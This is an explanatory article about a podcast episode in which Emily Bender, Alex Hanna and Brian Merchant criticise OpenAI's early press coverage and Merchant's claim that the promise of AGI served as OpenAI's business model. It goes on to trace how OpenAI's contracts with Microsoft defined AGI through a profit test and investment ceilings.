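# Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with Brian Merchant: AGI as OpenAI's Business Model

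## What is this podcast episode, and what is said in it?

*AGI Funny Business (Model)* (2024) is episode 46 of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast in which the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read documents about artificial intelligence aloud and criticize them. Their guest is the technology journalist Brian Merchant. They discuss how the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, helped the finances of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. All three speakers hold that for years OpenAI used this promise in place of a business plan. Bender and Hanna recorded the hour-long episode on 2 December 2024 and released it on 18 December.

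### The show, its hosts and their guest

Bender teaches at the University of Washington, and Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which supports the show. They use "hype" to mean claims about AI that go beyond the evidence and serve the people who make them. They began with a single live stream in August 2022. A Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had posted a long essay that relied on conversations with a chatbot, and Bender did not have time to answer it in writing. A colleague, Margaret Mitchell, had already suggested borrowing the format of Mystery Science Theater 3000, an old television comedy in which a man and his robot friends heckle bad films. The hosts recalled in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter that the essay took three streams to get through, and that by then they were enjoying themselves too much to stop.

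The format has stayed much the same. The hosts stream on Twitch, put a document on the screen, and read passages aloud, stopping to comment while viewers post in the chat. They finish with a quick review of recent news called Fresh AI Hell. The show is one-sided. Hanna said in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype* (Hendrix, 2023) that the technologies already had plenty of admirers and that she saw no need to praise them before criticising them. Bender repeated a journalist's remark that lots of people are paid to produce AI hype and nobody is paid to fight it.

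The AI Now Institute dates Merchant's report, *AI Generated Business*, to 21 November 2024, eleven days before the recording. The Los Angeles Times had laid him off as its technology columnist in January 2024, and the institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, then took him on as journalist in residence to study how AI companies make money, as Talking Biz News reported. His books include *Blood in the Machine* (2023), about the Luddites' nineteenth-century revolt against the automation of their trades and its modern parallels.

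### AGI and the changing shape of OpenAI

Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which depends on what a system can do in the economy, regardless of how it works internally. The company's launch announcement in December 2015 does not use the term. It refers to "human-level AI" and to systems that might one day match people on virtually every intellectual task (OpenAI, 2015). The passages that the three speakers read aloud do not use the term either. The speakers retroactively apply the charter's term to a launch that was vaguer about its goal.

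OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and has changed its legal form twice. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit to raise billions of dollars, much of it for computing (OpenAI, 2019). Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money in the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In October 2025 the company dropped the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held a stake worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by the chair of OpenAI's board (Taylor, 2025). When the three recorded their episode, this second change was still a plan, and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was trying to block it.

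### Three articles from the week of the launch

Most of the hour covers three news stories from December 2015. The first is Russell Brandom's report for The Verge, "Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit to stop AI from ruining the world", published on 11 December, the day OpenAI was announced. Brandom presented Musk as known for his fear of killer robots and finally acting on it, together with Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. The nonprofit would do open source research. Altman explained why using the example of Dr. Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers comedies. He argued that most people are good and together keep the bad ones in check, so many AIs in many hands would be safer than a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

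Bender complains that this is nonsense and that Brandom printed it without questioning it. Hanna finds all of the coverage "breathless" and attributes that to its being written before the "techlash", when opinion turned against the big technology companies. Merchant, who was then an editor at Vice's technology site Motherboard, says he does not mean to pick on Brandom, since nearly everyone covered the launch this way. He interprets the single overpowering AI in the Dr. Evil story as Google, and says that Musk had fallen out with one of Google's founders over AI and that OpenAI was a hedge against the company. Altman gained too, because he was not yet a household name and now appeared in headlines next to Musk.

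The record supports what Merchant says about Google. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk testified in 2026 that he helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and got the idea after an argument with its co-founder Larry Page, according to the CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. Merchant's suggestion that Musk was also jealous of Google's big projects is shakier, because it rests on a biographer's hint and on what Merchant himself calls subtext.

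Much of the charge that reporters copied out a press release is accurate. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and a launch-day news story in Fortune (2015) quoted the same sentence from the announcement's first paragraph, in which OpenAI described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Three days before the launch, Musk emailed Altman that the press would mostly quote the opening summary, and that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

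None of the three speakers mentions OpenAI's early funding, which would have been their best example. OpenAI announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. Fortune's reporter wrote that $1 billion had been donated, MIT Technology Review called OpenAI a billion-dollar nonprofit, and Wired put the sum in a headline. OpenAI (2024) later disclosed that the figure was Musk's idea, because he thought the $100 million the others had planned to raise would sound hopeless. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published those numbers during a lawsuit with Musk and had a strong motive to make him look bad, but the numbers don't make OpenAI look good.

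Still, "everybody" is too strong. On 14 December, a columnist in Fortune (2015) asked whether readers were frightened of intelligent machines dominating humankind, and answered, "Me neither." Merchant partly concedes this when he recalls that some people doubted Musk's sincerity at the time.

#### Levy's interview with Altman and Musk

The speakers find the most to discuss in the second article. Steven Levy interviewed Altman and Musk for Backchannel, his own publication, and Wired published the interview on 11 December as "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over". Levy made his name with *Hackers*, an admiring early book about computer pioneers, and both Merchant and Hanna regard him as a cheerleader whom the industry rewards with access. Bender notices that the page is time-stamped midnight and infers an embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set hour.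 Merchant thinks OpenAI "almost certainly" shopped the story to Levy, though he adds that one would have to ask. The time stamp is weak evidence, since Altman told Musk on the day of the launch that the news would come out at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time. Merchant's guess has better support, because according to the third article, which the speakers read a few minutes later, Levy's interview was timed to the launch.

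Levy wrote of "marquee hires", among them Ilya Sutskever, whose description as a "world class researcher" prompts the most original criticism in the episode. To Bender, a world-class researcher is someone who cites properly and connects new work to what others have done. Calling people "top" lets a writer place them without saying who they are, where they come from or what they work on. Hanna argues that talk of genius credits AI to a few men in rich countries and hides the large, badly paid workforce without which the systems would not exist. It also leaves out computing power, electricity and supply chains. Levy's phrase came more or less straight from OpenAI, whose announcement describes the founding team as "world-class research engineers and scientists". Hanna is right that computing power matters. By OpenAI's own account, its leaders realised only in early 2017 that AGI would need vast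 amounts of it, costing billions of dollars a year.

Altman and Musk gave Levy different reasons for making OpenAI a nonprofit. Altman said that because OpenAI was a nonprofit, its AI would be "freely owned by the world". Bender replies that this is not what nonprofit means. Musk said that a nonprofit with no duty to maximise profit would probably be a good thing. Bender rather likes this as a comment on Silicon Valley, but observes that this is not how things turned out. She might have liked it less had she seen an email that OpenAI (2024) published eleven days after the recording. In it, Musk told Altman on 20 November 2015, three weeks before the launch, that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

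The speakers next criticize OpenAI's claim to openness. Levy asked whether Google, which had just released its machine-learning software TensorFlow, wasn't already sharing its work. Altman wondered how much Google would share as "we get closer to something that surpasses human intelligence". Merchant thinks openness helped OpenAI, then a newcomer, hire engineers away from Google and look like the good side in a contest with it. Bender points out that OpenAI no longer discloses what it trains its models on. Private correspondence again supports the speakers, in blunter terms than their own. Within a month of the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

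Bender also objects to Altman's phrase "as we get closer", which assumes that machines will pass human intelligence. When Levy asked for an example of bad AI, Altman said the science-fiction cases were "years off", which likewise implies that they are coming. OpenAI made the same assumption in its launch announcement, where it wrote that no one could easily predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and began the next sentence with "When it does". Bender is right about this habit of speech, but she is objecting to Altman's wording, which leaves open whether his claim was true. Altman also named mass automation as a coming challenge, which Bender interprets as a sales pitch to companies that want to lay people off. This is less convincing, because OpenAI had nothing to sell them in December 2015.

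The interview's last theme is data. Altman planned to ask Y Combinator's start-ups for whatever data they felt comfortable sharing, and Musk would see what Tesla and SpaceX could contribute. Altman thought that all of Reddit's data would make a useful training set. He also compared people with cars, saying that when one Tesla learns something, every Tesla benefits at once, whereas only the person who reads a book gets smarter from it. Bender thinks this comparison reduces human learning to something like machine learning. Hanna mocks the assumption that any large amount of data will do, and asks what use Tesla's driving records would be to a language model. Merchant emphasizes how vague the plans were. He argues that neither man had worked much with AI, and that at this stage the company was "all vibes" and positioning against Google.

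#### Metz on the motives

Cade Metz's Wired article of 15 December had a headline describing Musk's billion-dollar plan as "about far more than saving the world". The speakers like this article least and read it least fairly. Merchant takes "far more" to mean something grander than saving the world, perhaps saving the universe, and Bender says that Metz keeps no critical distance. But the passages they then read out show Metz doing roughly what they ask of a reporter, and making Merchant's own points nine years before him. Metz introduced the world-saving story as "the message" that Musk and Altman had delivered. He explained that companies give software away in order to compete, because outsiders improve it for them and because it helps them recruit. He also allowed that Musk might have selfish motives as well as altruistic ones.

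Bender's smaller complaint is that Metz listed the motives and still concluded that the result would be "enormously beneficial" to AI. Her response is "Barf". He then moved from self-driving cars to common sense to superhuman intelligence, again citing "top researchers". Bender also disputes his account of neural networks, the layered programs behind most modern AI. Metz wrote that they approximate the web of neurons in the brain, and that a network fed enough photos, dialogue or driving data can learn to recognise a cat, carry on a conversation or drive. Bender denies the likeness to the brain and dislikes "feed" and "recognise", which make a program sound like a living thing with a mind. In her view, ChatGPT produces the form of a conversation without taking part in one.

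Hanna criticizes Miles Brundage, whom Metz quoted, for lending credibility to the possibility that AI could take over the world. Brundage was then a doctoral student and later became a senior policy researcher at OpenAI. He told Metz that no existing AI system was capable of this, or would be for the foreseeable future. Hanna's criticism seems harsh, because his statement was one of the more sober ones in that week's coverage.

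Metz also quoted Chris Nicholson, who ran a start-up in the Y Combinator programme and was sure that Airbnb had great housing data "that Google can't touch". Bender describes this as "saying the quiet part out loud". In her reading, other people's data would make these companies rich, and they told reporters so in 2015 without attracting much attention. Her point is fair, and together with Altman's remark about Reddit, the quote shows that people around OpenAI saw data as an asset from its first week.

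Merchant remarks that in 2024 Meta is the big company arguing for open source, and that nobody gives it the credit OpenAI once got. Bender answers that Meta does not deserve the "open source" label, because it releases model weights, the numbers that training produces, but neither the training software nor documentation of the data. She names the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo as one of the few serious attempts to do better.

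A viewer in the chat suggests that the press was soft because reporters had to reprint the press release or lose access to interviews. Hanna agrees and cites the critic Paris Marx's account of the journalist Kara Swisher, in which Swisher was friendly with Musk until he annoyed her. Merchant says he was soft too. He was writing for the Discovery Channel's websites when Musk was building up Tesla, and he remembers thinking that making electric cars was heroic.

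### Where the business model comes in

After discussing the articles, Bender turns to the business model in the episode's title, which is to build the AGI and let it work out how to make money. She is not sure whether any of the three articles contains it. Merchant correctly says that none does, explaining that they predate even the earliest thinking about a business model. Altman later confirmed this in a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, recalling that at the start "we did not contemplate products, a business model".

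Merchant is therefore gently correcting his hosts. Bender had opened the episode by saying that OpenAI's beginning hinged on the idea that AGI would figure out the revenue. In the episode's blurb, the hosts also date the promise to the founding, and write that Musk and Altman told investors that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would someday figure out how to turn a profit. The blurb is wrong on two points. In 2015 OpenAI was asking for donations rather than investment, and its announcement didn't mention large language models; the achievements it listed were in image recognition, translation and speech. The summary on DAIR's website is more accurate, saying that OpenAI "premiered with big fanfare and few plans for earning revenue".

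In Merchant's account, OpenAI started as a hedge against Google and a step up for Altman. People from Amazon and venture capital firms were present early on, so the company had access to money even when nobody had a plan for making it. Interest rates were near zero, companies such as Uber went a decade or more without a profit, and investors learned to fund a strong story and a founder's conviction. OpenAI spent some years on robots and video games, which Merchant thinks it chose with the press in mind, and at one point announced a language model that was supposedly too powerful to release. About halfway through this period, its leaders began to say on stage that they would ask AGI how to make money, and investors kept funding them. ChatGPT then came out in late 2022 without a business model. Merchant describes the two years since as an effort to turn "apocalyptic hype" into returns.

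Merchant spends only a few minutes on this argument, at the end of an hour mostly about other things. He gives hardly any evidence for it on air, so listeners have to go to his report for that. The hosts are already hurrying to the Fresh AI Hell segment, which opens with a Financial Times story from that same day about OpenAI exploring advertising.

The speakers mention Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest backer, only once, when Bender reads out a list of companies competing for researchers from Levy's article. Nobody mentions Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. They could not have discussed the contract's most striking term, which tied AGI to a level of profit, because it was first reported on 26 December 2024, eight days after the episode's release.

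## What does Merchant mean by AGI as a business model, and does his evidence show it?

In spring 2019, the technology journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman on stage for StrictlyVC, a venture-capital newsletter. She asked how OpenAI planned to make money, suggesting that it might license its technology or customize algorithms for paying clients. "The honest answer is that we have no idea," Altman said. He said OpenAI had never had revenue and had no plans for any. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to work out how to earn them a return. When people laughed, Altman granted that it sounded like an episode of the sitcom *Silicon Valley*, but insisted that he believed it.

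Merchant opens *AI Generated Business* (2024) with this exchange, which Levine still called famous six years after it took place, in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (2025). Merchant thinks Altman was earnest, because he had no need to pretend. Interest rates were so low that a start-up could admit with little risk that it had no revenue model.

Two other statements are better evidence of sincerity. Announcing its capped-profit company in March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it hoped to figure out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". People would do the figuring out in that version, but AGI would still come first. In January 2023, according to a transcript of StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), Loizos reminded Altman of his earlier answer, and he replied, "In some sense that's what's happening." OpenAI had built a system it couldn't work out how to monetize and had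 opened it to outside developers, who found uses for it. Altman was being generous to himself, since people rather than the system had found those uses, but his reply suggests that he hadn't meant the earlier answer as a joke.

### From a hedge to a sales pitch

A business model usually means who pays a company, and for what. Merchant stretches the term to cover two purposes he thinks the promise of AGI served for OpenAI. It took the place of a business model before ChatGPT, and afterwards it helped to sell fairly ordinary business software.

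Merchant's argument starts with the hedge against Google that he described on the podcast. Musk had put $5 million into the AI company DeepMind and tried to talk its co-founder Demis Hassabis out of selling to Google, but Google bought it in 2014. That year Musk began warning in public that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. Merchant suggests that such warnings were partly a way to hold back a competitor.

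Merchant next points to cheap money, which let investors fund companies on the basis of a story. He compares OpenAI with earlier technology companies that made grand promises. Apple still sold hardware in shops, and Uber had a popular app even if its finances never quite worked. OpenAI went further, making its promises with no revenue at all.

The story then needed a good name. "AI" had become too familiar to excite anyone, and "AGI" sounded new. Merchant finds a precedent in "artificial intelligence", a term the computer scientist John McCarthy said he invented when "trying to get money for a summer study" in 1956. In Merchant's account, talk of AGI brought OpenAI press coverage, researchers, capital and a reputation for caution. Google held back a chatbot partly for fear of bad publicity, while OpenAI released ChatGPT and met little hostility.

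After ChatGPT became a hit in late 2022, OpenAI needed revenue quickly, and most of it came from companies. Merchant argues that AGI appeals to managers who want to cut labour costs because it lets them feel they are buying the most powerful software from its safest supplier. The charter's definition of AGI, which stresses economically valuable work, already described what these managers want. Merchant jokes that Altman never had to build AGI to ask it how to make money, because the answer was obvious from the start.

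Merchant's point about interest rates fits 2019 but fits later years poorly. By his own dates, the Federal Reserve began raising rates in December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, and the industry was laying people off by 2022. Microsoft committed its $10 billion in January 2023, when rates were no longer low. Merchant's stronger point is that Microsoft stood to profit from nearly any outcome, because it would get a cut of OpenAI's sales and was supplying much of its investment as cloud computing, which is a good reason to invest whether or not AGI ever arrives.

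Merchant also overstates how long OpenAI went without a plan. He writes that it had no business model at all before ChatGPT and its image generator, DALL-E. Yet he records that in July 2019 OpenAI announced it would license some of its technology through Microsoft, which was one of Loizos's two suggestions. He also writes that OpenAI began selling access through an API, which lets other companies build on its models, after ChatGPT's release. Altman told Loizos in the StrictlyVC interview that these sales began around the middle of 2020, though he admitted they didn't bring in much. OpenAI had investors but no announced way of earning money for only about four months, from March to July 2019.

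Merchant gives the least evidence for the step about managers. He shows that OpenAI sells to large companies and that its employees co-wrote a 2023 paper on how many jobs language models might affect. He thinks the paper also served as an advertisement. But he doesn't quote a manager who bought the software because of AGI.

### The timeline

Merchant's main evidence is a chronology of the words OpenAI used for its goal. He concludes that the company reached for "AGI" at crucial points in its fundraising, or when it wanted to remind the press how much was at stake. The entries that matter most are these:

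| Date | What OpenAI announced | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Its launch as a nonprofit | "human-level AI" |
| June 2016 | Its technical goals | "safe AI" |
| November 2016 | A cloud-computing deal with Microsoft | "democratizing access to AI" |
| February 2018 | New funders, and Musk's departure | "breakthroughs in artificial intelligence" |
| April 2018 | The charter | "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" |
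| February 2019 | GPT-2, a text generator it would not release | Merchant quotes only the press |
| March 2019 | The capped-profit company | "safe AGI" |
| July 2019 | Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion | "beneficial AGI", in the headline |
| January 2023 | Microsoft's $10 billion | No mention of AGI |
| May 2024 | A safety committee and a new model | "our path to AGI" |

GPT-2 was a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI published a paper on it and let reporters try it, but said it was too worried about the model to release it. Wired called it "too dangerous to make public" in a headline, and according to Merchant the story got OpenAI more attention than anything since its launch. A month later the company restructured. Merchant brings up OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 with Bender and Hanna (2024) in *AGI Funny Business (Model), with Brian Merchant*, and Bender remembers researchers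 in her field laughing at it as marketing.

The timing was convenient, but OpenAI had said beforehand that it would do this sort of thing. In an undated copy of its mission page, apparently older than the charter, OpenAI said it expected "to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

That page also counts against Merchant's claim that the charter of April 2018 centred AGI for the first time, because it is older than the charter and already gives the mission as "to build safe AGI". Reporters at the time also treated the charter as a turn, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described OpenAI as "all-in on AGI". In June 2016 OpenAI (2016) had still written "safe AI". So did Open Philanthropy (2017), a charitable funder, when it explained a $30 million grant to the company, although it listed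 the mission page among its sources. The wording therefore probably changed around 2017, when OpenAI had donors and no investors. Merchant could reply that OpenAI also had reason to impress donors, and that its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions.

Merchant writes that OpenAI published the charter "just before" it restructured, but the two were eleven months apart. OpenAI's own history of the period still supports his argument. According to it, the founders decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit company, so they knew when they wrote the charter that they would be looking for private money. But OpenAI's Jack Clark (2018) also used the new mission wording in testimony to Congress nine days after the charter, where he had no investors to persuade.

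The $10 billion deal is the largest in the table and fits the pattern worst, because OpenAI's announcement of it didn't mention AGI, as Merchant himself points out. He lists five announcements of funding or computing deals between 2016 and January 2023, and the passages he quotes mention AGI in only two of them, both from 2019. His explanation for January 2023 is that ChatGPT was growing so fast that OpenAI didn't need the term. Two months later, when growth was perhaps slowing, Microsoft's researchers published a paper finding "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. This reasoning makes the theory very hard to test, because it can explain any mention or omission of AGI by how much attention OpenAI needed at the time.

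In any case, Altman was still talking about AGI. Days before the deal, he told Loizos that OpenAI was "very much here to build AGI" and that its products were tactics in service of that. Less than two weeks after the deal, Fortune (2023) quoted him imagining "all these ways that it breaks capitalism". Merchant can also point to OpenAI's 2025 post about raising $40 billion, which Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 143* lists under the title "New funding to build towards AGI".

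### What the founders wrote in private

Merchant describes a shift from "safe AI", which suited idealistic researchers and headline writers, to AGI, which suited businesses. That may be right about OpenAI's publicity, but AGI was already the goal. On 24 June 2015, almost six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk a plan for an AI lab that would "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The Verge (2026) reports that the email was Exhibit 5 in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It was already public by then in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which was online by mid-November 2024, shortly before Merchant's report came out.

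It's unclear from the email whether Altman was sincere, because he was also pitching to a very rich man whose support he wanted. On the podcast, Merchant says Altman professed to share Musk's fears in order to become "a remora on Musk's power" (a remora is a fish that hitches rides on sharks). Altman was also thinking about publicity. The Decoder reports that in the same exchange he suggested delaying a public letter on AI regulation to fit the lab's progress, so he could present it as something he had been considering "now that we are doing this".

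Later emails are harder to explain as salesmanship, because people who regard AGI as a slogan don't usually argue over who might use it to become a dictator. According to the index kept by Tech Emails, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman during the founders' arguments over who would control the company, warning that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", a worry he said they shared.

These emails also support a rival explanation of the timeline, that OpenAI talked about AGI when raising money because it wanted the money for AGI. OpenAI traces its 2017 realisation about computing power to its work on a system that played the video game Dota. That June, Musk wrote that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint". A month later, Sutskever estimated that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". On the day OpenAI restructured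 in 2019, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the purpose was "to raise more capital as we attempt to build safe AGI". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, called even Microsoft's first billion "petty cash" beside what the company thought it needed.

OpenAI assembled much of this history to defend itself against Musk, so its choice of emails deserves some suspicion. But Musk and Sutskever wrote them years before the lawsuit. The rival explanation also predicts the correlation Merchant found. Similarly, a hospital can mention its new wing in every appeal for funds without having invented the wing to raise money.

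May 2024 is more useful for telling the two explanations apart, because OpenAI wasn't announcing any fundraising. It was facing several scandals, the worst of them Scarlett Johansson's accusation that it had imitated her voice without permission. OpenAI announced a safety committee and added that it had begun training a new model that would bring it closer to AGI. A wish to change the subject explains the timing of that claim, but a need for computing power doesn't.

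But this is one phrase in one post, and OpenAI uses the term all the time. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), a note about charitable spending, begins with the AGI mission. To show that the company saves the term for difficult moments, Merchant would also have to count how often it appears in quiet weeks, and he doesn't. His timeline also omits OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which the company pointed out that its nonprofit could cancel its equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it. That is a strange thing to tell investors if the company talks about AGI to attract them.

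### Does it matter whether they believed it?

Merchant answers much of this by calling it "immaterial" whether the people involved believe in the dangers of AI, though he adds that many clearly do. He argues that the dangers work as marketing either way, because a product that might be all-powerful is more alluring to an executive.

This reply is sound but limited. A warning can produce the same headline whether the founder is sincere or cynical, so neither the 2015 email nor Altman's earnestness in 2019 refutes the claim that talk of AGI had a commercial effect. Merchant's evidence for that effect is strongest on press coverage, and GPT-2 is a clear example. His evidence on investors is weaker, though a later example supports him. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites his report alongside a March 2025 Wall Street Journal story whose headline gave a $30 billion value for the start-up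 Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI.

But the reply can't establish a commercial motive, and Merchant often writes as if he had shown one. He calls talk of superintelligence a "business and retaliatory tactic", and says that by 2024 AGI had become "purely a marketing term, disconnected entirely from the research sphere". His example is MavenAGI, a customer-support company that uses OpenAI's technology and whose launch OpenAI celebrated on its website. The name of another company's product is very weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers were trying to build. And if the argument works equally well whether or not they believed in AGI, it can't show that they didn't.

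Merchant's evidence also doesn't show that AGI is a fiction. Whether anyone can build it depends on what the systems can do, not on when a company issues a press release. Merchant uses McCarthy's case to show that AI began as a marketing term. But although McCarthy coined the term to help him get money for a summer study, researchers then spent decades working on the thing he had named.

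## What did "AGI" mean in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft?

On 26 December 2024, five weeks after Merchant's report came out, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. Under their contract, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would shrink once OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. They agreed on a definition in 2019 and added a test based on profits in 2023. In 2025 they brought in outside judges, and six months later they apparently agreed that little would depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

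### The clause of 2019

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" rather than build a product, which would have meant changing its focus. The deal excluded AGI itself. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, and could then cut off Microsoft's access. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the aim was to keep a technology that might change the world from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

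The contract stayed private for almost seven years, until it was released in May 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The 36-page agreement defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is the charter definition changed from the plural to the singular. The Verge quoted this central definition in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

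That phrase suits a mission statement better than a contract. It leaves undefined which humans the system has to outperform, how much work counts as "most", and who measures it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that companies need something more concrete if their agreement depends on knowing when AGI has arrived. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a system qualified, and the decision belonged to OpenAI's board, even though OpenAI stood to gain from deciding that it did.

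Microsoft probably accepted these terms because it expected to lose nothing by them. In January 2018 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told colleagues that Musk was describing OpenAI as close to big AGI breakthroughs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", according to emails quoted by PC Gamer. Scott wrote this eighteen months before the deal and wasn't discussing the clause, so the email is only suggestive. But The Decoder also reports that people laughed at the clause at the time.

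### The profit test

The companies added their second test, "sufficient AGI", in January 2023, when Microsoft committed another $10 billion. According to The Decoder's summary of later reporting by The Information, OpenAI's board would have to find that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors could claim, and Microsoft would have to approve the method behind that finding. If both happened, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end.

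This definition makes some sense because OpenAI was still a capped-profit company, and an AI able to earn the maximum could in principle pay off all the company's investors. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, giving its investors "a check for their capped return", saying "bye", and going back to benefiting humanity.

The Information's wording, which Willison reproduces, was that OpenAI's systems must have "the ability to generate" $100 billion in profits to count as AGI, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to earn the money first. Many people have since repeated that the companies defined AGI as $100 billion in profits. The Verge's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and the $100 billion AGI question* (2024), published the day the story broke, described AGI as "returning $100 billion or so in profits". The difference is large because OpenAI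 didn't expect an annual profit until 2029 at that time, as The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted. Requiring OpenAI to earn the profits would have put AGI many years away whatever the technology could do, but if a credible forecast was enough, its board could have tried to declare AGI much sooner. That is presumably why Microsoft wanted a say in how the board made the forecast.

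The reports also differ on how the two tests fitted together. In December 2024 The Information wrote that AGI would be achieved "only when" the systems had this earning power, which makes profit the only test. The Decoder's summary of the same story added the profit requirement to the charter definition, so a system would need to pass both. By 2025 The Information described sufficient AGI as a second provision alongside the original one, which still let OpenAI's board act alone. This last version is the most plausible, because Microsoft spent much of 2025 trying to remove the original clause and would have had little reason to do so if OpenAI could not act without its approval.

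What Microsoft would have lost is less clear. One source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed up to 2030, AGI or not. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who was arguing that Microsoft had got too much, likewise said at the trial that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. Yet when OpenAI announced a new agreement in October 2025, it listed rights to post-AGI models among the changes. Perhaps Microsoft already had some access after AGI and stood to lose mainly its exclusivity, but OpenAI hasn't published the 2023 terms.

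### The $92 billion target

The trial did clear up where the money figures came from. Before it began, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the investment terms in a ruling available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Microsoft invested in three main rounds, each with its own ceiling on what it could take out:

| Year | Microsoft invested | Most it could take out | Multiple |
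|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's board the same $92 billion total in a January 2023 memo, GeekWire reported. When Molo said this was "not bad", Nadella replied that Molo should also write down "zero" or "negative", because Microsoft could have lost everything. The investments "worked out well because we took the risk", Nadella testified, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

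The ceiling also rose by 20 percent a year from January 2025, though the sources differ on how much of it rose. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the increase applied to the full $92 billion, on top of adjustments for inflation. Before inflation, that is about $110 billion after one increase and $191 billion after four. Gonzalez Rogers mentions the increase only for the $60 billion from 2023. If only that part grew, the total would be $104 billion after one increase and $156 billion after four. Molo told the court that the $92 billion would more than double in under four years, which is true only if the whole amount grew.

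None of this produces exactly $100 billion. The Information described that figure as the maximum for the "earliest investors, including Microsoft", so it may be Microsoft's $92 billion plus smaller amounts for a few others. It can't be the maximum for everyone, because David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have needed $275 billion to pay all its investors in full under the 2023 agreement. The nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, about a fifteenth of Microsoft's. If the board had used the profit test, the companies could have argued over whose profits counted, and the threshold might have been nearly three times as high.

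If the profit test followed the ceilings, the yearly increases would have made this worse for OpenAI. The required profit would have risen every January, so OpenAI's AI would have had to become capable of earning more just to stay equally close to counting as AGI.

### The dispute of 2025

By 2025, the two companies had opposing interests in how AGI was defined. An early declaration of AGI would free OpenAI from the exclusive rights held by Microsoft, its largest partner, and even the possibility of one was useful in negotiations. Microsoft was better off with a definition that was hard to meet, or with no AGI clause at all.

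The two chief executives talked about AGI in ways that suited their companies' interests. Altman suggested that it was within sight. Nadella called such talk "AGI hype" and "benchmark-hacking", meaning that a company can pick tests its system will pass and then announce a milestone. He said the real test would be the world economy growing by 10 percent a year. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls that rate improbable, and under Nadella's standard Microsoft would have kept its rights for a very long time. Neither man was a neutral judge of how close AGI was, though both may have been sincere. Altman had been talking about building AGI since 2015, and Scott's scepticism in 2018 suggests that Microsoft had doubts long before it had a financial reason to.

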